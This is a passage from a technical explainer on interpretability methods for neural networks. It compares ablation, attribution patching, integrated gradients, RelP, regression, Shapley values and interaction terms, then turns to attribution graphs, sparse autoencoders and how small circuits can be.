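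Single ablations can also hide the early steps of a calculation, because dependence does not always pass along a chain. For example, if a hiker ducks to avoid a rolling boulder, his ducking depends on the boulder and his survival depends on his ducking, but he would have survived without the boulder. In Pythia-70M, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promoted the next item, but the circuit did not show what produced that feature. Mueller therefore traced the influences on that feature instead of those on the final output, and found features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

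Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown true overdetermination in a large language model, meaning that several components act at once and each is sufficient alone. When an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each cause has some measurable effect on the score, as each of the two hundred signals does.

The same problem arises when researchers use a cutoff to decide which components belong in a circuit. With a cutoff of 0.05, a search of the invented network would discard all two hundred signals that favoured A and keep only the component that opposed A.

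## Methods for dividing an output among internal causes

Besides ablating one component at a time, researchers can measure what each component contributes by scoring components with gradients, switching off many at once, or looking for patterns across thousands of inputs. When the components' effects add up, as in the invented network with two hundred small signals, all these methods give each small signal a contribution of 0.02. Their results differ when components depend on one another or feed the same threshold.

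The disagreement is easy to calculate with two small functions. Suppose components a and b both equal 1 on the prompt and 0 at baseline.

- max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise, so the output requires both.
- min(1, a + b) equals 1 if at least one is on, so either is enough.

In both cases the output rises from 0 to 1, and a method has to divide that 1 between a and b.

### Changing one component at a time

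Single ablation scores a component by replacing its value with a baseline and subtracting the resulting margin from the margin in the ordinary run. Patching does the same with a value from another prompt. Suppose two components, a and b, both equal 1 and have baselines of 0. If the output is max(0, a + b − 1), removing either component lowers it from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. If the output is min(1, a + b), both components score 0 because removing either one leaves the output at 1.

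One can also start from the baseline and switch on one component at a time. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) call this denoising, and they call the method that starts from the ordinary run noising. Denoising reverses the scores, so a and b each get 0 in the first function and 1 in the second. Using both methods therefore distinguishes the two functions, but takes twice as much computation.

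Testing each component takes a separate run of the network. According to Kramár and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion components on a 1,024-token prompt, if each neuron is counted separately at every token position. Testing them all at a thousand runs per second would take a month.

Ablating a weak signal on its own measures its effect without sampling error, but the measured effect includes other components' responses to the ablation, so self-repair can hide most of the signal's contribution.

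### Gradients in place of repeated runs

The *gradient* of the margin with respect to a component is the rate at which the margin changes when the component's value changes slightly. A single backward pass, which works from the output back through the layers, calculates the gradient for every component. Multiplying each gradient by the component's value gives *gradient times activation*:

score = h × ∂M/∂h,

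where h is the component's activation and M is the margin. This equals the effect of setting h to zero if the margin depends on h in a straight line. *Attribution patching*, or AtP, makes the same approximation for patching:

estimated change in M = (h_ref − h) × ∂M/∂h,

where h_ref is the component's value on the other prompt. It takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to score all components.

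Gradients give the same scores as ablation on the two functions. At a = b = 1, the first function rises by 1 for each unit of a or b, so both inputs score 1. The second is already flat, so both inputs score 0. A gradient can also be zero when ablation would have a large effect. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, from the blog Unofficial Google Data Science, gives the example of min(x, 5) at x = 8, where the gradient is zero but setting x to zero would lower the output by 5.

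The same post describes an image classifier that gave a photograph of a fireboat a score of 0.999961 for "fireboat". The products of each pixel and its gradient added up to less than 0.00005 of that score. When the researchers dimmed the photograph towards black, the score rose steeply at low brightness and was nearly flat above a fifth of the original brightness. The pixels mattered, but a small change to the full-brightness image hardly affected the score.

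Attention weights have the same problem. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.998, and patching lowers that token's score before the softmax by 12. The weight falls to about 0.003, but the gradient predicts a drop of only about 0.02. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Correcting all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra runs.

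*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) cautions that gradients compress complex interactions into a single number that depends on the input. This matters more for some tasks than others. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), input times gradient selected attention heads and MLPs about as well as integrated gradients, which requires more computation, on a subject-verb agreement task, but it did far worse on four arithmetic tasks.

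Gradients should suit weak signals, because a network's response is closer to linear over a small change. Kramár and colleagues accordingly recommend AtP for neurons and attention heads and are less sure about whole layers. But they tested how well AtP ranks the most influential components in Pythia models, and give no evidence about how accurate the sizes of its scores are. They also recommend checking the top-ranked components by patching each one individually, which leaves the estimates for thousands of weak signals unchecked.

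### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

*Integrated gradients* avoids the flat region by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the baseline to the actual input. For input xᵢ with baseline xᵢ′, the score is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt,

where F is the output and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a number of steps, each of which needs a backward pass. The code in the fireboat post uses 50 steps.

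Suppose a and b rise together from 0 to 1 in both functions. The first function stays at 0 until both reach 0.5, then has a gradient of 1 with respect to each. The second has a gradient of 1 with respect to each until both reach 0.5, then stays flat. Each gradient averages 0.5 over the path, so a and b each score 0.5 in both functions. The scores add up to the output of 1, a property called *completeness*, but they no longer show whether the output required both components or only one.

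For internal components, completeness holds when the scores cover one whole layer. Adding scores from several layers would count the same signal once for each layer it passes through.

The result also depends on which components change value along the path. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which a single neuron changes from its value on another prompt to its actual value while the rest of the network runs normally. Integrating the gradient over that path recovers the effect of patching that neuron. Applied this way to the two functions, integrated gradients would give 1 each for the first and 0 each for the second, as ablation does.

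*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed it. Arora and colleagues use a version called RelP, which treats the network as linear for a given prompt. To do this, it fixes the values that the prompt produces for the attention weights, the divisor in the rescaling step, and the factor by which each neuron's activation function multiplies its input. It then calculates gradients as usual in one backward pass.

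RelP needs one more rule for places where the network multiplies two signals. If u = 3 and v = 2, their product is 6. The gradient is 2 with respect to u and 3 with respect to v, so gradient times activation gives each signal a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both scores, so they add up to 6.

At a = b = 1, the same approach gives a and b a score of 1 each in max(0, a + b − 1), and the constant −1 brings the total down to the output of 1. The function min(1, a + b) can be written as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). Here the inner maximum is zero at a = b = 1, so a and b score 0 and the constant 1 gets the whole output. In both cases, the scores add up to the output only when the constants are included.

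Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP took one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. In almost all settings, RelP was better at selecting a small set of components that preserved the model's preference for the right verb.

However, holding the attention weights fixed leaves out some indirect effects. The four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small affect the output mainly by changing the name movers' attention weights on "John", and RelP would assign them no credit for this effect.

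### Switching off many components at once

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimate scores by regression. Their method, COAR, has three steps:

1. Switch off a random 5% or 10% of the components, run the network on the input and record the margin.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with different random sets.
3. Find the constant b and the scores w₁, w₂, … that best predict the recorded margins, where the prediction is b plus the scores of the components left on.

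The scores that regression gives a and b depend on how many components are off at a time. If each is off independently in 5% of runs, a scores 0.95 in max(0, a + b − 1), where it matters only when b is on, and 0.05 in min(1, a + b), where it matters only when b is off. If each were off in half the runs, a and b would score 0.5 in both functions.

Shah and colleagues used 50,000 random sets for a small image classifier, 100,000 for ResNet-50 and 200,000 for a vision transformer. They count 22,720 components in ResNet-50, each a filter that detects one pattern across the image. They then switched off new random sets of 5% of ResNet-50's filters and compared the predicted margins with the real ones. The average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for scores from single ablations. Squared, these correlations mean that a straight-line fit explains about 42% and 12% of the variation. Two methods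 based on integrated gradients also had low correlations.

The predictions get worse as the sets grow beyond the size used in the regression. Shah and colleagues fitted the regression for the small classifier with 10% of filters off, and the correlation fell from 0.74 at that level to 0.70 with 12.5% off and 0.68 with 15% off.

Measuring weak signals this way takes many runs, because halving a score's standard error requires four times as many. Suppose the margin varies by 0.5 logits between runs for reasons the scores don't capture, and each component is switched off in 5% of runs. The standard error of each score is then about 0.023 with 10,000 runs, which is larger than a signal of 0.02, and about 0.007 with 100,000 runs.

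Shapley values need even more runs, because they average a component's effect over every order in which the components could be switched on. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimate them from a random sample of orders. They studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose layers each contain eight blocks called experts, two of which process any given token. The model has 256 experts, so there are 256! possible orders. They sampled 1,000, which can require up to 256,000 versions of the model, and the calculation took just under nine days on one high-end chip.

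Two components can be switched on in only two orders. The second one switched on gets all the credit in max(0, a + b − 1), while the first gets it all in min(1, a + b). Averaging over the two orders again gives each component 0.5 for both functions.

The table compares the scores. Its costs are for one input, and the last two rows use typical numbers from the studies.

| Method | Cost | Score for a and b in max(0, a + b − 1) | Score for a and b in min(1, a + b) |
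|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation or patching | One run per component | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation, attribution patching | One backward pass and one or two runs | 1 | 0 |
| RelP | One backward pass and one run | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all components moving together | 10 to 50 backward passes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regression, 5% of components off | 50,000 to 200,000 runs | 0.95 | 0.05 |
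| Sampled Shapley values | 1,000 orders, with up to one run per component in each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The methods also give different results when one component responds to another. In the version of the invented network where the opposing component cancels 87.25% of the small signals' contribution, direct logit attribution gives each small signal 0.02, while single ablation gives it 0.00255. Each small signal's Shapley value is about 0.0113, the average of the two, because the opposing component comes before the signal in half of the orders in which the components can be switched on.

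Sampling error is a particular problem when the quantity being divided is which output wins. In the original invented network, each small signal has a Shapley value of 0.0093 for the win, because adding it turns a loss or tie into a win in about 1 of every 107 orders. With 1,000 sampled orders, the standard error is about a third of that value. Reducing the error to a tenth of the Shapley value would take about 10,600 orders, or some two million runs.

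Dixit and colleagues also measure how widely contributions are spread across a network's units. They square each unit's contribution, convert the squares into shares of their total, and calculate the entropy of those shares. The resulting index ranges from 0, when only one unit contributes, to 1, when all contribute equally. In small networks that classified handwritten digits, the index was higher without regularisation, a training penalty that keeps weights small.

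The index squares each contribution, so large ones dominate it. The invented network scores only 0.014 because the opposing component accounts for over 99% of the squared total, even though the two hundred small signals together outweigh it. A low score therefore does not rule out a distributed cause.

### Interaction terms

An *interaction* is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. For two components, write v(ab) for the output with both on, v(a) and v(b) for the output with one on, and v(∅) for the output with both off. Then

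interaction = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅).

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for max(0, a + b − 1) and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for min(1, a + b). It is positive when the components depend on each other to affect the output and negative when they duplicate each other. It therefore distinguishes the two functions, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley values each give both functions the same attributions.

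A negative interaction can have other explanations. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies models that control robots, measures interactions between blocks of input from earlier and later in a task. It interprets a positive value as two blocks complementing each other, and a negative value as either redundancy or suppression, where one block counteracts the other.

*IMPACT-VLA* averages each interaction over many combinations of the other blocks, because the same pair can interact differently in different contexts. In the invented network with the opposing component on, A wins if at least 175 small signals are on. The interaction between any two small signals for the win is +1 if exactly 173 others are on, because A needs both, and −1 if exactly 174 others are on, because either is enough. It is 0 if all 198 others are on. An average that gives equal weight to each possible number of other signals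 would also be 0, because the +1 and −1 cancel.

Larger groups can have interactions that no pair within them reveals. For example, an output might require three components at once. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, use a general formula for the interaction within a set S:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of members of S, and v(T) is the output when only the members of T are on. The formula starts with the output for the whole set and subtracts everything that smaller groups already explain. Adding the interactions of all possible sets, including the single components and the empty set, gives the network's output exactly.

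The difficulty is the number of sets, which doubles with every additional component because each component can be in or out of a set. Ten components have 1,024 sets, twenty have about a million, and the 201 components of the invented network have about 3 × 10⁶⁰. Considering only pairs leaves 20,100 sets in the invented network, but about 680 million among the neurons of GPT-2 small.

Most of these interactions may be negligible. Cheng and colleagues calculated them between selected patches of an image and found that about 22 per image had a substantial effect in networks trained on MNIST, and about 46 in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They argue that these are enough to approximate the network's output for every combination of hidden and visible patches.

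Their result concerns parts of the input, so it may not carry over to internal components. The short list also depends partly on how they describe the interactions. The formula above suits cases where all members are needed, and they add a second type of interaction for cases where any one member is enough. With the first type, min(1, a + b) has three terms (+1 for a, +1 for b and −1 for the pair), while with the second it has only one (+1 for the pair). Cheng and colleagues divide the output between the two types in whatever way gives the shortest list.

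### Effects that cancel

A component can have two large effects that nearly cancel. It might add 1.00 to the margin directly and cause later layers to subtract 0.90, for a total effect of 0.10. If a gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99 instead of −0.90, and the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90% too low.

When Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching (AtP) with full patching in Pythia-12B, two of the neurons that AtP most seriously underrated had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Self-repair produces this combination of a large direct effect and a small total effect, so AtP is likely to miss components that the network compensates for.

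Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through each layer in turn, recalculates every component's score each time, and averages the absolute values. This adds one backward pass per layer. Suppose that, in a network of 32 layers, the whole indirect effect in the example passes through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives a score of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.01. GradDrop adds these up and divides by 31, so the component's score rises from 0.01 to about 0.04. That is still below the true 0.10 but may be high enough for the component to be selected for individual patching. Kramár and colleagues call the combination of GradDrop and the softmax correction AtP*.

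Effects can also cancel across prompts. A head that adds 0.5 to the margin on half the prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the rest has an average effect of zero. AtP avoids this by taking the absolute value for each prompt before averaging. The resulting scores measure the size of a component's effect but not which output it favours, and they no longer add up to the margin. In the invented network, the absolute contributions total 7.49, while the margin is 0.51.

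Kramár and colleagues check for components that AtP* has missed by patching random sets of components outside its top list. They use the results to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, an upper limit on the effect of any single missed component. This limit is a poor guide to the components' combined effect. If no missed component had an effect above 0.02, two hundred of them could still add 4.00 to the margin.

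### Patterns of contribution in image classifiers

In image classifiers, a component's effects in different parts of an image can cancel out. A channel applies one filter at every position, and it may support the predicted class at some positions and count against it at others. If these effects total +5.0 and −4.8, the channel's net contribution is 0.2, the same as if it had little effect at any position.

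In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how channels in ResNet-50 contribute to the predicted class. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This link weakened through the network, so later channels tended to act more consistently for or against the predicted class. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels detect edges and textures that are similar across neighbouring positions, and that opposing contributions remove this repetition.

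Their method, contribution decomposition or CODEC, looks for groups of channels that contribute together:

1. Choose a number to explain, usually the logit of the class that the network ranks highest.
2. Use integrated gradients with ten steps to calculate every hidden unit's contribution to that number.
3. Add up each channel's contributions over all positions, and repeat for 50,000 images.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a small number of recurring patterns, called modes. Each mode assigns a weight to every channel.

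Training the autoencoder takes about three to seven minutes per layer. The modes accounted for an average of 85% of the variation in the contributions.

Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations, increasingly so in later layers. Many active channels therefore have little effect on the answer. Modes built from contributions matched particular classes more closely than single channels did, although the autoencoder had no access to the class labels. Modes built from activations matched classes less closely, especially in the middle layers.

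Melander and colleagues then tested the modes by switching off channels. For the class "black widow", they removed the 2% of channels that mattered most in the two modes most closely associated with it. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise the chosen class and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, channels chosen by contribution were better targets than channels chosen by activation. The method worked less well on a vision transformer.

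CODEC can group many weak signals into one mode if they regularly contribute to the same images, but it inherits the limits of integrated gradients. When two channels belong to the same mode, the mode doesn't show whether the output requires both or whether either would be enough. The mode analysis also used only positive contributions, so in the invented network it would keep the two hundred small signals and discard the component that opposes them.

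### From scores to claims about a set

Each kind of score supports a different claim. Single ablation shows how much the margin changes on a given prompt when one component is set to a particular value. A gradient shows how sensitive the margin is to a small change in a component. An integrated gradient or Shapley value gives a component's share of the total change from a stated baseline, under a particular rule for dividing it. Regression estimates a component's average effect when a random fraction of the others are missing.

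A component can contribute a lot to an output without being specific to the task. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) found that a component's contribution can differ from its causal effect on a task whose circuit was already known. Some components acted like a constant bias, contributing the same amount whether or not the input contained the task. Components that mattered for the task contributed a different amount without it. Running the network on a matched prompt without the task can therefore separate the two kinds of component.

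Showing that several components together produced an output requires changing all of them in the same run. With a = b = 1, removing both inputs lowers the output of either max(0, a + b − 1) or min(1, a + b) by 1, but adding up the effects of single ablations predicts a drop of 2 for the first function and 0 for the second. Shapley values always sum to the correct total for the pair, but here they are wrong about removing one input. They assign 0.5 to a in both functions, while removing a alone lowers the output by 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

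Shah and colleagues ran such a test on a photograph of a ballpoint pen that ResNet-50 had labelled "keyboard". They used COAR's scores to choose three filters, about 0.01% of the total, and switched them off together. The network then gave the right label, and its average margin on other images did not change. This shows that the wrong label depended on those three filters when the rest of the network was unchanged, though switching off other sets of filters might also have corrected it.

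The combined effect of removing many units can be hard to predict from their individual scores. When Dixit and colleagues removed the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic, Mixtral's accuracy on school maths problems fell by 14 percentage points from about 65%. Removing a single high-scoring expert had a similar effect. Dixit and colleagues note that one cannot tell from individual contributions whether units are redundant.

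Removing a set of components tests whether the output depends on it, while keeping the set and replacing everything else with baseline values tests whether it is sufficient to produce the output. Suppose a and b are both 1, with baselines of 0. The output of min(1, a + b) stays at 1 whether a is removed or kept alone, so a is sufficient but not necessary. The output of max(0, a + b − 1) falls from 1 to 0 in both tests, so a is necessary but not sufficient. Showing that a set is both necessary and sufficient therefore requires both tests, and comparing the results with those for random sets of the same size shows whether the choice of components matters.

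Scores still help researchers choose which sets to test, since they can't test every set. But a list chosen by single ablation or gradients would leave out both inputs to min(1, a + b), so a researcher who tested only the listed components would never remove the pair together.

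## How much of an output a short list of causes explains

After scoring every component, researchers still have to decide how many to include in the explanation. Three components may account for nearly the whole margin, but if the margin is spread across thousands, any list short enough to read will leave most of it out.

### Counting the contributors

The *effective number of contributors* measures how concentrated the causes are. If the components contribute c₁, c₂, … to the margin, then

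N = (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)² / (c₁² + c₂² + …).

If n components contribute equal amounts and the rest contribute nothing, N equals n. The more unequal the contributions, the smaller N is.

For the two hundred small signals in the invented network, which contribute 0.02 each, N = 4.00² / 0.08 = 200. If we include the opposing component, which contributes −3.49, N falls to 7.49² / 12.26 = 4.6. That component dominates the squared terms, as it did in the index that Dixit and colleagues use, so it is better to count the two sides separately, which gives 200 supporting signals and one opposing component.

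Even on one side, N can be low when many small contributions make up much of the total. If one component contributes 1.00 and a thousand others contribute 0.001 each, N is only 4.0, although the thousand small components supply half of the total. Counting how many of the largest contributors are needed to reach a given share of the total is a useful check. In this example, reaching 80% takes 601 components.

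### One feature or a hundred neurons

Both counts depend on how one divides the network. Suppose a network represents a feature by activating 100 neurons equally, and each neuron adds 0.05 to the margin. N is 100 if each neuron counts as a cause. But a single coordinate that measures how far all 100 neurons have moved together can describe the same activity, and then N is 1, with one feature contributing 5.00. The set of coordinates used to describe the network's activity is called a *basis*, and changing it can change the number of causes without changing the network.

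Arora and colleagues found that, for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from MLP neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the individual numbers in the MLPs' output vectors. They think this is probably because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Nothing similar encourages features to line up with the numbers in the output vectors.

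A *sparse autoencoder* learns a new basis for a layer's activations. Given an activation vector x, it calculates

f = σ(W₁(x − b) + c) and x̂ = W₂f + b,

where f lists the strengths of the features, σ sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to make the error, x − x̂, as small as possible while keeping few features active.

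### Building an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's state at one layer, but an explanation also has to show how earlier features produce later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, do this with attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another and the output on one prompt. They built graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The method has five steps:

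1. Train replacement features for the MLPs. A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. In the *cross-layer* version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record what the features miss. The difference between each true MLP output and its reconstruction becomes an *error node*, a fixed vector that makes up the shortfall.
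3. Hold the attention weights and the rescaling divisors fixed, as RelP does, so that the direct effects between features are linear.
4. Calculate the edges. The edge from feature s to feature t is a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t. An activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give an edge of 0.6.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

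Before pruning, the edges into a feature add up to its input, just as the terms in direct logit attribution add up to a logit. The feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold.

The research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its own initial, and these feed features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

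### What the features miss

The error nodes guarantee that the graph reproduces the model's logits exactly, even if the features are poor. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that leads back to one ends there without an explanation.

To measure how much the features explain, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale those into each node to sum to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

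B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error node. The feature in turn gets 75% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 25% from another error node. Paths from the tokens then carry 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of the influence on the output. This is the *replacement score*. The *completeness score* is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Here it is (1 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.75) / 1.60, or 66%.

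| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

If these errors are shares of squared length, as the training objective suggests, the missing vectors are about 34% and 47% as long as the full outputs. Errors also build up when the features run without error nodes to correct them. Run this way, the research model's features produced the same top token as the model itself on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

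On one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on that output began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Paths between single-layer features tend to be longer, so they have more chances to pass through an error node.

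A graph can show much less of the calculation when the prompt is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

### What pruning removes

The default pruning settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges, and reduces completeness by about 20%. The pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

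The table shows how the threshold affects the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group".

| Influence threshold for nodes | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by 0.04. On average, a node added in the second step therefore contributes about a tenth as much as one added in the first. A few dozen nodes explain most of what the features can explain on this prompt, and many other nodes each add a little more.

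Pruning by absolute influence, like using a fixed cutoff, can give the wrong answer when signals oppose each other. In the invented network, an 80% threshold would keep the opposing component and 125 of the small signals. Their total is −0.99, so the pruned graph would favour B.

The number of nodes also depends on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features, so using a larger one can lengthen the list of causes for an output even when the model stays the same. The researchers make graphs readable by manually grouping features with similar roles, such as three that respond to "digital" in different contexts.

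The graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores. In another test, they perturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over further layers. To change the model's output, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect that such interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

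### Adding attention to the graph

Holding the attention weights fixed can remove the most important part of an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traces the completion to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why any attention head attended to it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's choice by splitting its attention score into pairs of features. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the dot product of query and key becomes

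score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ), plus terms for constants and errors.

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the query's position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key's position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 such terms.

In the Sally example, the most important terms suggested that the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the second signal in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they also froze the attention of all the other heads, suppressing the signal in fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate for the suppression. If so, the number of heads in the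 explanation depends on whether this self-repair is allowed.

The extension has drawbacks. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so Kamath and colleagues switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. This makes each route short enough to trace, but effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. The terms also explain only a head's score for one position, but its attention weight on that position depends on its scores for all the other positions too.

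Some gaps remain even when the graph includes attention. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the new graph showed that heads attended to tokens with features marking the correct answer. It did not show how those features arose at "1945", because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

### Evidence for short lists

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers may not need replacement features to find small circuits. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do". For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested those neurons on 40 more pairs.

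Let m(C) be the average margin when every MLP neuron outside the circuit takes its average value, m(M) the margin of the full model, and m(∅) the margin when all MLP neurons take their average values. The circuit's faithfulness is

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

With about 200 neurons, faithfulness was close to 1. When the researchers ablated only those neurons, faithfulness was close to 0. The circuit was therefore nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for the margin. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the researchers counted each one separately at every token.

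This is good evidence that a few hundred neurons control the choice between two forms of a verb. It does not show that these neurons produce the verb on their own, because the attention heads keep working and the margin between the two forms leaves out anything that raises both equally. A circuit that reproduces the average margin also may not reproduce the model's mistakes.

The connections between the neurons are less concentrated. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

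Another approach is to train a network to have short explanations. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

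One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In this circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Across the tasks, ablating the circuits severely harmed performance, while replacing all activations outside them with averages preserved it.

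Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. This average should become too small in a long list, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model then wrongly closes nested lists with a single bracket. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The simplified account of the circuit, with seven nodes, was enough to predict this error, but it leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

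These results show that a network can perform some tasks with very few parts and that ordinary training spreads the same work across more parts, but not that large models have equally short explanations. Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the tasks were simple choices between two tokens.

### What larger dictionaries still miss

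If sparse autoencoders missed only rare features, larger ones should gradually remove their errors. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear map to predict each error vector from the original activations, then split the error into the part the map predicted and the remainder.

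About half of the error was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. In the middle layers studied most closely, larger autoencoders with the same number of active features had less of this predictable error. The remaining, non-linear error stayed almost constant across autoencoder sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

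The predictable part of the error may contain features that a larger autoencoder would learn, which fits the idea of a long tail. The non-linear part seems different. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, and those trained on the non-linear part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable features. Using autoencoder outputs from earlier layers to help predict the activations reduced the non-linear error, while a slower search for the best features on each input reduced it only slightly.

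The model also uses the information in the error. Leaving out either part raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. This doesn't establish how much the error contributes to any one margin, because that depends on the error's direction.

### Controlling an output with a few components

In the invented network, strengthening the opposing component by 15%, from −3.49 to −4.01, makes B win. Changing one component is therefore enough to control the output, even though the two hundred small signals made A win in the original run. A researcher can control an output by setting components to any values that work, but an explanation of the output has to use the values the components actually had.

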